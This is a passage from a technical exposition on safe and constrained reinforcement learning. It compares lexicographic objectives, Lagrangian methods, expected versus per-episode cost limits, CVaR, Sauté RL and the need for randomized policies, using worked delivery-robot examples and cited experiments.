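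The lexicographic objective has a solution, which depends on the ranking. If risk ranks first, the agent chooses A, the only option that meets the risk limit, and accepts a noise of 3. If noise ranks first, it chooses B and accepts a risk of 2. The rewards of the two options do not affect the choice.

A Lagrangian learner gives each limit its own multiplier instead of ranking the limits. Here both multipliers start at 0 and use the same step size, and the options have equal rewards. The noise multiplier rises by twice the step size each time the agent picks A, and the risk multiplier rises by one step size each time it picks B. A scores better only when the risk multiplier is more than twice the noise multiplier, so the agent settles into a cycle of one A and four Bs while both multipliers grow without bound. Its average risk is 1.8 and its average noise is 1.4, so it misses both limits,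 whereas ranking the limits in either order would have met one of them.

That mixture happens to minimize the sum of the squared violations, but which mixture does so depends on the units. If the designer measured noise in units half as large, with a limit of 2, the agent would choose A only once in 17 rounds.

The example also shows why Slater's condition has to hold for all the constraints together. With both limits raised to 1.1, A is strictly below the risk limit and B is strictly below the noise limit, but still no mixture meets both. The appendix of the augmented Lagrangian paper defines a separate gap for each constraint, as the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy that constraint. Here both gaps are 0.1, so positive separate gaps do not guarantee a feasible policy.

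*Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same dependence on ranking for a method that trains one neural network per cost. In each state, the controller looks for an action that meets all the constraints. If there is none, it finds the longest list of constraints, starting from the top of the ranking, that some action can meet. Among the actions that meet that list, it chooses one that minimizes the cost of the next constraint. The paper describes the result as satisfying the maximum number of ordered constraints. Because the constraints are ordered, an action that meets only the first of ten beats one that misses the first and meets the other nine.

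### When a lexicographic solution exists

The existence theorem of Miura and colleagues guarantees that a lexicographic objective has a solution only under two assumptions: some policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state, and any policy that may fail to do so has infinite cost on the top-ranked objective. The second assumption guarantees that the optimal policy reaches the goal, because the budget on the top-ranked objective keeps that policy's cost finite. A collision cost breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, the robot that never leaves its charging station has a finite collision cost but never reaches the goal.

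The first assumption also fails if the robot has a small chance of breaking down for good on every trip, because then no policy reaches the goal with probability one. If every step before the goal also has a positive cost on the top-ranked objective, all policies have infinite expected cost, so that objective ranks a careful policy no higher than a reckless one. Discounting or a time limit removes this problem as well, because it keeps every cost finite.

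### A policy or an alarm

Having a solution even when no policy meets the threshold is useful for an agent that is already running. If a corridor floods halfway through a delivery and every remaining route is over the budget, a planner that returns only "infeasible" leaves the robot without instructions. Standing still may be a bad choice if the robot is in a doorway or on a staircase. Under the lexicographic objective, the robot takes the safest option left.

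The drawback is that the violation can go unnoticed. With the extra cost of 0.5, a robot that must commit to one route takes the detour whether the budget is 1 or 0.4, so someone watching only its behavior cannot tell that it meets the first budget but not the second. An infeasible budget is often a sign that something else is wrong. The extra 0.5 might come from a faulty sensor that records a collision whenever the robot leaves its dock, and a solver that reported infeasibility would give the designer a reason to investigate. If the budget is a legal limit, the right response may be not to deploy the robot at all.

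However, a Lagrangian learner doesn't report an infeasible threshold either. It returns a policy and a large multiplier, and a multiplier that is still rising may only mean that training hasn't finished. In the robot example, the multiplier rises during the first ten updates whether the budget is 0.4 or 0.5.

The lexicographic objective can also give up a lot of reward for a small gain in safety. Suppose the robot can also stay put, with a cost of 0.49 and a reward of 0. With $d=0.4$, no option meets the threshold, so the robot compares the costs directly and stays put. It gives up a reward of 6 to reduce its expected cost by 0.01. With $d=0.5$, staying put and the detour would tie on safety, and the robot would make its deliveries. An infeasible threshold therefore brings back the strict ordering that thresholds were meant to avoid. If the robot's cost estimates are off by more than 0.01,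 it may not get the gain in safety either.

A designer can prevent this by adding a slack $\delta$ to the lowest attainable cost. With $\delta=0.02$, costs up to 0.51 would tie and the robot would take the detour. The effective budget should be $\max(d,\,c^*+\delta)$, so that the slack applies whether or not the budget is feasible. If the slack applied only to infeasible budgets, a budget of 0.48 would allow the detour while a larger budget of 0.495 would rule it out.

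### Checks, reports and fallbacks

The simplest precaution is to minimize the cost alone before training for reward. With one constraint, this means solving an ordinary MDP, and the budget $d$ is feasible exactly when the minimum cost is at most $d$. If the robot has no option to stay put, its minimum cost is 0.5, so the designer learns before any further training that no policy can meet a budget of 0.4.

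When the minimum comes from a learning algorithm, finding a policy clearly below the budget shows that the budget is feasible, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is infeasible, because a better algorithm might succeed. The penalized score can prove infeasibility. A policy that meets the budget has a penalized score at least as high as its reward, so if the highest score over all policies is below the lowest possible reward, no policy is feasible. For the robot's three routes, the lowest reward is 6. After ten updates with $d=0.4$, the highest penalized score is $6-2.1\times0.1=5.79$, which proves that no route meets the budget. The proof requires the true maximum score, so the score of a merely good policy found by a learning algorithm is not enough.

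With several constraints, the check is whether the linear program for the constrained MDP has a solution. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains, an algorithm can determine this in polynomial time if the problem is well-conditioned. The check becomes NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, when the constraints use many different discount factors or when the designer allows only deterministic policies.

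In the proof for deterministic policies, an agent moves along the edges of a graph and earns a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the starting vertex. If the graph has $N$ vertices, two constraints can force the agent's return to equal what it would earn by coming back to the start every $N$ steps. A deterministic policy can earn exactly that only by visiting every other vertex once before it comes back. Checking feasibility would therefore show whether the graph has such a tour, and deciding that is a classic hard problem. Solving the lexicographic objective exactly is at least as hard, because the solution would also show whether some policy meets all the thresholds.

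A lexicographic method should also report how far its policy exceeds each limit. For the robot, the report would be "cost over budget by 0.1", and for the two-option example with risk ranked first, "risk within its limit, noise over by 2". The designer could then see that the opposite ranking would exceed the risk limit by 1, and decide whether the ranking was right. If the thresholds have to change, the method in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* can use the new ones without retraining its networks.

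For an agent in operation, the designer can choose a fallback policy in advance, such as returning to the charging station and calling a person. The fallback should be checked as carefully as any other policy, since staying put in the example still incurs a cost of 0.49. One workable arrangement sets two limits on the lowest attainable cost. If that cost is at or below the first limit, the agent optimizes reward as usual. If it is between the two, the agent follows the lexicographic rule and reports the violation. If it is above the second, the agent switches to the fallback and waits for someone to decide.

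## Expected cost and cost in each episode

A feasible budget can limit either the expected cost or the cost in each episode. With its original costs, the shortcut meets a budget of 2 on average, but one trip in ten costs 20. A designer who chose 2 as the most harm a single trip may do would not want the robot to take the shortcut.

A cost limit can apply to the average over episodes (the expected criterion) or to each episode (the per-episode criterion). Thresholded lexicographic objectives and constrained MDPs can both use either.

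### Clipping before or after averaging

For the thresholded lexicographic objective, the two criteria differ in the order of clipping and averaging. Let $X=-C$ be the safety return of an episode and $t=-d$ the threshold. The definition used so far averages the returns and then clips the result, which gives $\min(\mathbb{E}[X],t)$. The per-episode version clips the return of every episode and then averages, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\min(X,t)]$. It is never the larger of the two:

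$$\mathbb{E}[\min(X,t)]\le\min(\mathbb{E}[X],t).$$

The clipped return $\min(X,t)$ never exceeds $X$ or $t$, so its average is at most the smaller of $\mathbb{E}[X]$ and $t$. It equals that smaller value exactly when all the returns lie on one side of the threshold (returns equal to $t$ count as on either side). If some episodes fall below the threshold and others exceed it, clipping removes the surplus from the good episodes, so that surplus can no longer offset the shortfall in the bad ones.

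In terms of cost, the per-episode version minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(C,d)]=d+\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+],$$

where the excess $(C-d)^+$ is the amount by which an episode goes over $d$, or 0 if it stays within it. With $d=2$, the shortcut has a clipped cost of 2 on nine trips in ten and 20 on the tenth, which averages 3.8. The detour and the corridor both average 2. They tie on safety, so the robot takes the corridor for its reward of 6.5. Under the expected criterion it would take the shortcut, with its reward of 10.

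The earlier equivalence carries over if we treat the expected excess as the cost and set its budget to 0. If some policy keeps every episode within $d$, the per-episode lexicographic objective has the same solutions as a constrained problem that requires $C\le d$ in every episode. If no policy does, the lexicographic objective minimizes the expected excess first and uses reward only to break ties. Suppose an accident costs 20 and happens on one in 1,000 trips by the detour and two in 1,000 by the corridor. The expected excess over 2 is 0.018 for the detour and 0.036 for the corridor, so the robot takes the detour however large the reward for the corridor. Where every route carries some risk, a designer may prefer to allow a small positive expected excess, such as 0.05.

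### The same distinction in multi-objective learning

In research on learning with several objectives, a utility function $u$ turns a vector of returns $G$ into a single number, and it can be applied after averaging the returns or before. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines scalarised expected returns (SER) as the utility of the average, $u(\mathbb{E}[G])$, and expected scalarised returns (ESR) as the average of the utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$. SER is the more common criterion in multi-objective planning and reinforcement learning, while most work on multi-objective games uses ESR.

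*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses medical treatment as an example of when ESR is appropriate. A patient weighing a cure against side effects cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. SER suits someone affected by the combined results of many episodes, such as the owner of a robot fleet who pays for scratched paintwork.

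Choosing between expected values and values in each episode can reverse the ranking of two policies. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy has an expected return 1.5 times as high as another's on both objectives, yet its utility is zero in every episode. This can happen if each episode gives a return on only one objective and the utility multiplies the two returns.

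Clipping is a utility function of this kind, applied to the safety return. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) lists saturation, where more of something stops adding value, among the preferences for which the order matters, and a threshold is a form of saturation. The paper also describes a third possibility, applying the utility to the reward of each time step. For safety, that would mean a separate limit on each step. This can't replace a limit on the episode, because with a limit of 2 per step, ten steps can still add up to 20.

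### Three limits on single episodes

Wachi and colleagues' survey of constraint formulations covers two of the usual ways to limit single episodes. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability one:

$$P(C\le d)=1.$$

A chance constraint tolerates some violations. In Wachi and colleagues' version, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state must be at most a chosen level. The same idea applied to total cost is

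$$P(C>d)\le\delta.$$

The survey's seven formulations do not include a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. With $\alpha=0.1$, it is the mean cost of the worst tenth. It has a convenient formula,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[(C-\nu)^+]\Big),$$

and the constraint is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$. Some authors use $\alpha$ for the share of episodes left out of the average instead of the share included, so a limit at "$\alpha=0.1$" can mean the worst tenth or the worst nine tenths.

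For the three routes and $d=2$, the measures are:

| Route | Reward | Expected cost | Expected clipped cost | Probability of staying within 2 | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor | 6.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 20 |

The corridor remains the best route under either an almost-sure limit of 2 or a limit of 2 on the mean of the worst tenth of episodes. A chance constraint allows the shortcut with $\delta=0.1$ but not with $\delta=0.05$.

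A chance constraint does not limit the size of violations. A route that costs 1,000 on 5% of trips and nothing otherwise passes a chance constraint with $\delta=0.1$, although its expected cost is 50 and the mean of its worst tenth is 500. The CVaR limit $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ is stricter. It guarantees that fewer than a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceed the budget $d$, because if a share $\alpha$ or more did, the average of the worst share $\alpha$ would also exceed $d$. It also guarantees an expected cost of at most $d$, because the average of the worst episodes is at least the average of all of them.

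A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may still apply only to expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs during training meets the budget. The probability is over the randomness in training, and a policy meets the budget if its expected cost is at most $d$. The paper points out that single trajectories may still cost more.

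### Which limits are ordinary budgets

In the simplest case, the cost $C$ is 1 if a single failure event, such as an accident, happens and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of the accident. A chance constraint that limits this probability to 5% then gives an ordinary constrained MDP with a budget of 0.05. The shortcut has an expected cost of 0.1, which exceeds the budget, so it is excluded. A thresholded lexicographic objective with its threshold at −0.05 would also exclude it.

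This works only if the agent incurs the cost once and without discounting. If it incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least the probability of entering an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues derive this from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. A budget on the expected number of unsafe steps therefore also limits the probability of entering an unsafe state, but it can be too strict. For example, a robot with a 1% chance of getting stuck in an unsafe area for ten steps has an expected cost of 0.1, so a budget of 0.05 rules out its policy even though the probability of failure is far below 5%.

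Discounting has the opposite effect. With $\gamma=0.99$, an accident at step 100 counts for 0.37, so a 10% chance of one adds 0.037 to the expected cost and stays within a budget of 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a cost of this type over steps 0 to $T$. Without discounting, its constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, which guarantees a failure probability of at most $\delta$. With discounting, the probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$. The paper restores the guarantee with a tighter constraint, which amounts to a budget of $\delta\gamma^T$ on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps. With $T=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, that budget is about 0.018, so a 10% chance of the late accident exceeds it. The undiscounted constraint and the tighter discounted one are each sufficient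 but not necessary for the chance constraint.

Converting a constraint on the whole trajectory into an equivalent sum over steps requires some memory in the state. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) makes this conversion by adding variables that carry the relevant history. Another variable tracks the discounting, because the paper discounts the objective but not the constraint.

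If the state includes the right information, each of the limits above can be written as a budget on an expected cost. The table assumes nonnegative costs and no discounting.

| Limit | What the state must also record | What the agent pays | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most $d$ | Nothing | The ordinary cost | $d$ |
| Failure probability at most $\delta$ | Whether a failure has happened | 1 at the first failure | $\delta$ |
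| $P(C>d)\le\delta$ | Cost so far | 1 when the total first passes $d$ | $\delta$ |
| $C\le d$ in every episode | Cost so far | 1 when the total first passes $d$ | 0 |
| $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ | Cost so far | Each unit of cost above a level $\nu$ | $\alpha(d-\nu)$ |

The CVaR row comes from rearranging the formula for a fixed $\nu$, so the designer has to solve the problem for a range of $\nu$ values and keep the solution with the highest reward. No memory is needed when $d=0$. An expected cost of 0 then means that every episode has cost 0, so the expected and almost-sure constraints coincide.

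Despite their name, the chance constraints in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* are budgets on expected discounted cost, with each threshold divided by $1-\gamma$. If a violation costs 1 per step, each budget limits the expected discounted share of time spent in violation. A 1% limit would allow a controller to violate the constraint for about one step in every hundred, even if it did so in every episode.

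### From an expected budget to a probability

An ordinary expected budget already implies a weak chance constraint. By Markov's inequality, a cost that is never negative satisfies

$$P(C\ge k)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k}$$

for any positive level $k$, because the episodes that cost $k$ or more contribute at least $k\,P(C\ge k)$ to the average. To keep such episodes to a share $\delta$, it is enough to set the budget at $\delta k$. If the designer wants a cost of 20 or more in at most 1% of episodes, an expected cost of at most 0.2 ensures it.

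The bound is exact for the shortcut, whose expected cost of 2 gives 10%, the true probability of a cost of 20. For the corridor, the bound is 5% but the true probability is 0. A budget of 0.2 excludes the corridor because its small, steady costs add up to more than the budget, even though the accident that the budget is meant to prevent can never happen there. The robot then has to take the detour.

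Ignoring the small costs gives a better bound. For any level $\nu$ below $k$,

$$P(C\ge k)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[(C-\nu)^+]}{k-\nu}.$$

With $\nu=1$, the corridor has no excess and satisfies any limit, while the bound for the shortcut is $0.1\times19/19$, or 10% as before. However, the agent's state must include the cost so far for the agent to know when that cost exceeds $\nu$.

By the same reasoning, the mean cost in the worst tenth of episodes is at most ten times the overall mean. Real policies come close to this bound. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained agents on simulated tasks with a budget of 25 per episode. On a task where a robot pushes an object to a goal, one method had a mean cost of 20 overall and 204 in the worst tenth of episodes. Allowing for rounding, nearly all the cost fell in that tenth. A budget of 2.5 on expected cost would have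 guaranteed a mean of at most 25 in the worst tenth, if the method could have met it.

### Adding the cost so far to the state

To keep every episode within a cost limit, an agent has to know how much cost it has already incurred in that episode. Suppose a delivery has two legs, and no episode may cost more than 2. The first leg costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on the crowd. On the second leg, the robot chooses between the corridor and the detour, and only this leg earns a reward.

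| Rule for the second leg | Expected reward | Expected cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the corridor | 6.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Always the detour | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Corridor only if the first leg cost 0 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 2 |

Under the expected criterion, the robot always takes the corridor, and half of its episodes cost 3. Under the per-episode limit, the best rule depends on what happened earlier. If the state records only the robot's location, the robot has to take the detour every time. Choosing at random would not help, because any chance of taking the corridor puts some episodes over the limit.

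Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. Their name stands for "safety augmented". The variable starts at $z_0=d$ and follows

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, each step simply subtracts its cost. Since costs are never negative, an agent that goes over budget stays over budget. From then on, the method replaces the reward with a large penalty $-n$, and any standard learning algorithm can work on the modified problem.

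With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy with finite value solves the almost-sure problem exactly, because any chance of going over budget would make its value infinite. Sootla and colleagues also show that as a finite penalty $n$ grows, the optimal values converge to those for the infinite penalty.

A finite penalty only approximates the limit. Suppose the robot receives $-n$ instead of the reward when a trip costs more than 2. The shortcut is then worth $0.9\times10-0.1n$, which is less than the corridor's 6.5 only if $n$ exceeds 25. If the accident happened on one trip in 1,000, $n$ would have to exceed 3,490. Rarer violations need larger penalties, and very large penalties make learning harder. In a balancing task with a double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues saw fewer outlying episodes as they raised $n$ from 0 to 100, but more at 10,000 and 100,000. They attributed the increase to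 numerical problems.

The double pendulum experiments also showed that an average can hide differences between starting states. Agents trained by two standard methods for expected budgets met the budget on average, but their costs varied widely. They concentrated on the task from some starting states and on safety from others. The same kind of learner performed better overall when the state included the remaining budget. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the remaining budget from the state, the agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task, like the robot that always takes the detour.

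Another advantage is that the designer can change the budget without retraining the agent, because the budget is only the starting value of a variable. A policy trained with a budget of 60 worked about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some outliers. Policies trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within the limits more reliably.

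### Successors to Sauté RL

The penalty in Sauté RL is the same whether an episode goes over budget by 0.1 or by 100. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticize it for this reason, since an agent that is far over budget learns little about how to do better. They keep the running cost in the state but leave the reward alone, and limit the expected excess instead:

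$$\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+]\le0.$$

The per-episode lexicographic objective minimizes this quantity. Slater's condition always fails for this constraint, because no policy can make the excess negative. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a small positive excess, so that the Lagrange multiplier can fall again once the agent behaves safely.

One experiment compared limits on mean cost with limits on excess cost in CarGoal1, a simulated navigation task with hazards and a cost budget of 25. The results cover five training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes per run.

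| What the method limits | Cost so far in the state | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Mean cost | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Expected excess | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Expected excess, random budgets in training | Yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Adding the cost to the state did not make individual episodes safer while the limit was still on the mean. Replacing that limit reduced the share of episodes over budget from 32.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowered the return by about 18%. Some of that loss is probably due to imperfect learning, since a mean cost of 2.9 leaves most of the budget unused. The method trained on random budgets had a higher return but exceeded the limit more often.

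Tetteh and Fleming had less success on similar tasks. They first tested five standard algorithms for expected budgets on three navigation tasks, again with a budget of 25. The worst tenth of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget on average. Most of these policies also had a mean cost over the budget, so they failed the expected-cost criterion too. One policy that met the budget on average had a mean cost of 19 across all episodes and 139 in its worst tenth.

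Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter methods on PointGoal1, a navigation task with a simpler robot. One method put the remaining budget in the state, as in Sauté RL, and others penalized the estimated tail of the cost. In every case the return fell towards zero as the penalty grew, while the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth within budget and still earned high returns, including ordinary methods trained with a lower budget for expected cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Almost every episode on the running tasks was both safe and rewarding, compared with only 7% on one navigation task.

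The CarGoal1 results suggest that navigation is not the whole explanation. If the 0.7% of episodes that exceed the budget have a mean cost of 33.3, and all others cost at most 25, the mean of the worst tenth is at most about 25.6. That is very close to what Tetteh and Fleming require of a safe policy. The robots and the learning methods both differed, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference. But setting the right per-episode limit does not guarantee that a learner will find a policy that meets it and still completes the task.

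The added variable can also help enforce a limit on expected cost. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies an agent that runs without episodes and must keep its long-run average cost within a limit. The variable tracks the accumulated violation, which shrinks when the agent takes steps that are safer than required. The agent loses reward when the violation grows and regains it when the violation shrinks, and the loss per step has an upper bound. Because the limit applies to an average, later caution can make up for an earlier violation, whereas an overspent budget in Sauté RL never recovers.

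## Why the optimal policy may need to randomize

Under the expected criterion with a budget of 1, the best single route for the delivery robot is the corridor, which has a reward of 6.5. The robot can do better by tossing a fair coin before each trip, then taking the detour on heads and the shortcut on tails. Its expected cost is then $\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times2=1$, which meets the budget, and its expected reward is $\tfrac12\times6+\tfrac12\times10=8$.

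### How much a coin toss is worth

If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$ and the detour otherwise, its expected cost is $2p$ and its expected reward is $6+4p$. For any budget $d$ between 0 and 2, the best choice is $p=d/2$, which gives an expected reward of $6+2d$.

| Budget $d$ | Best single route | Its reward | Best probability of the shortcut | Reward with randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
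| 0 | Detour | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Detour | 6 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 1 | Corridor | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1.5 | Corridor | 6.5 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 2 | Shortcut | 10 | 1 | 10 |

A robot that can randomize never uses the corridor, because the even mixture earns more reward at the same cost. Randomizing also makes the robot's reward less sensitive to the exact budget. Lowering the budget from 2 to 1.99 reduces the reward by 3.5 units for a deterministic robot but by only 0.02 for one that randomizes.

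The timing of the toss matters in practice. A robot that tosses the coin once, on its first day, and then always takes the same route also has an expected cost of 1 before the toss. But its average cost over the following year will be close to either 0 or 2. If it tosses the coin before every trip, the average approaches 1.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which a deterministic policy loses almost all of the possible gain. An agent starts in a left state with probability $\beta$ and in a right state otherwise, and only the first step counts. In the right state, it earns a reward of 1 and a safety value of 1. In the left state, it can stay, which gives a reward and a safety value of 0, or move right, which gives a reward of 1 and a safety value of −1. The expected safety value must be at least 0.

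With $\beta=0.51$, always moving has an expected safety value of −0.02, which just misses the threshold. The only other deterministic policy is to stay, which earns an expected reward of 0.49, the lowest of any policy. Moving with probability 0.96 meets the threshold and earns 0.98 out of a possible 1.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent uses each action in each state, counting later uses for less:

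$$x(s,a)=\sum_t\gamma^t P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

This is the discounted version of the expected visit counts in the earlier linear programs for stochastic shortest paths. For a discounted constrained MDP, the linear program is

$$\max_{x\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a')\ \text{ for every } s,\qquad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

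where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$ and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. The flow equations again balance arrivals and departures in each state.

A solution $x$ gives a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. This policy is stationary, meaning that its probabilities depend only on the current state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that for any policy, even one that uses the whole history, there is a stationary policy with the same expected reward and cost. We build it by applying the formula to the original policy's occupancy measure. When $\gamma<1$, the flow equations have only one solution for fixed action probabilities, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure, which determines their expected reward and cost.

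The robot problem with $d=1$ has one state and one step. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the probabilities of the detour, corridor and shortcut, the program is to maximize $6x_1+6.5x_2+10x_3$ subject to $x_1+x_2+x_3=1$ and $x_2+2x_3\le1$. The feasible solutions form a triangle whose corners are "always the detour", "always the corridor" and the even mixture of detour and shortcut, with rewards of 6, 6.5 and 8. A linear objective over a triangle is highest at a corner, so the even mixture is optimal.

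Corners also explain why one budget requires randomizing in at most one state. At a corner of a linear program, the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting $x\ge0$. If the policy visits $k$ states, leaving out the others gives $k$ flow equations and one budget constraint, so at most $k+1$ of the $x(s,a)$ are positive. Each visited state has at least one positive value because the agent must take some action there. That leaves at most one extra positive value, so the agent randomizes in at most one state, and between only two actions.

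Suppose a delivery has two legs and a total expected-cost budget of 3. On each leg, the safe route has cost 0 and the fast route has cost 2. The fast route gives 4 more reward than the safe one on the first leg and 3 more on the second. The best policy always takes the fast route on the first leg, where the gain is larger, and takes it half the time on the second, which uses the remaining budget of 1. The extra reward is $4+1.5=5.5$. Taking the fast route with probability 0.75 on both legs would have the same expected cost but give only 5.25 extra reward. A deterministic policy can take the fast route on only one leg, so its extra reward is at most 4.

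With $n$ budgets, the same count allows up to $n$ extra actions, in one state or spread over several. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves this bound for problems with countably infinitely many states, provided some policy is feasible.

A policy with few extra actions can still randomize many times, because the agent makes a new random choice each time it returns to a state where the policy randomizes. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) proves that there is another kind of optimal policy, which randomizes only up to some step and is deterministic afterwards. Its total number of extra actions is at most the number of constraints, but the agent has to keep track of time.

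A single stationary policy is not always optimal. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) study problems defined by the probability of returning to certain states infinitely often. They prove that every feasible problem has an optimal mixture of two stationary policies. If the agent has one bit of memory, both policies can be deterministic, but the agent still mixes them.

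A policy can also use memory instead of a coin flip. In the earlier two-leg delivery, the first leg costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on the crowd. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut on the second leg if the first was quiet and the detour if it was crowded. This rule is deterministic, but the second leg still has an expected cost of 1 and earns 8 on average, as it does with a coin. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, note that deterministic policies with memory can do better in every objective than deterministic policies without it. Under an expected budget, memory has this advantage only if the agent isn't allowed to randomize.

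### The lexicographic objective needs the same mixture

The even mixture, the detour and the corridor all have a clipped safety value of −1. The mixture has the highest reward of all the policies that tie at −1, so the thresholded lexicographic objective also selects it if the designer allows randomized policies.

In an example from Miura and colleagues, an agent can reach its goal by either of two paths. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path costs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The lowest attainable first cost is 0, so a slack of 0.3 lets the agent take the lower path with probability 0.3. Its expected second cost is then 0.7. The only deterministic policy within the slack always takes the upper path and has a second cost of 1.

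Observed differences between the two formulations often come from the algorithms. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning picks one action in each state, so it can't produce a mixture. Miura and colleagues make the same point about weighted sums and about lexicographic value iteration, the slack-based method of Wray and colleagues. An experiment that compares one of these methods with the linear program for a constrained MDP changes both the objective and the set of allowed policies. A fair test would either allow randomization in both formulations, for example by using CM-Map for the lexicographic objective, or forbid it in both.

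### Why the right penalty still misses the mixture

A designer might hope to avoid the linear program by finding the optimal Lagrange multiplier and then solving an ordinary MDP with the penalized reward. For the robot, the optimal multiplier is 2, and the scores $J_R-2J_C$ are:

| Policy | Reward | Expected cost | Score at $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Corridor | 6.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
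| Shortcut | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Even mixture of detour and shortcut | 8 | 1 | 6 |

At this multiplier, the detour, the shortcut and every mixture of the two have the same score. A standard MDP solver returns one of the deterministic policies, so the robot either takes the detour and leaves the budget unused or takes the shortcut and uses twice the budget. At any other multiplier, a single route scores highest.

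*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls this the "scalarization fallacy". The solution of the constrained problem maximizes the penalized reward at the optimal multiplier, but so do other policies, some of which are not solutions. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with equal probability, all of Alice's strategies have the same expected winnings. But unless Alice also plays each move with equal probability, Bob can profit by changing his strategy.

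The missing condition here is that the policy must spend exactly the budget. Suppose that two deterministic policies both maximize the penalized reward at the optimal multiplier, with expected costs $c_1<d<c_2$. Following the second with probability

$$p=\frac{d-c_1}{c_2-c_1}$$

and the first otherwise gives an expected cost of $d$ and solves the constrained problem. For the robot, $p=(1-0)/(2-0)=0.5$.

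A learner that adjusts the multiplier during training has the same difficulty. With $d=1$ and a step size of 0.1, the robot starts on the shortcut, and the multiplier reaches 2 after 20 updates. The robot then alternates between the two routes as the multiplier moves up and down by 0.1. Its average cost approaches 1 and its average reward approaches 8, but its policy at any moment is to always take the detour or always take the shortcut, and the designer gets whichever one is current when training stops. Saving the policies and drawing one at random before each trip would recover the mixture. Because the final policy can differ from the average in this way, it is useful that Lu and colleagues' guarantees cover the final policy and not just the average.

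*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests changing the policy gradually and the multiplier faster. In a simulation with one state and two actions, where the best policy takes each action half the time, the policy settled near that mix when updated this way. With the speeds reversed, it kept swinging between always taking the first action and always taking the second. According to the post, nearly all papers that use two speeds change the policy faster than the multiplier. The evidence for the suggested method is this one small simulation, which had no noise, and the post lists a proof that the method works as an open question.

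### The independence axiom

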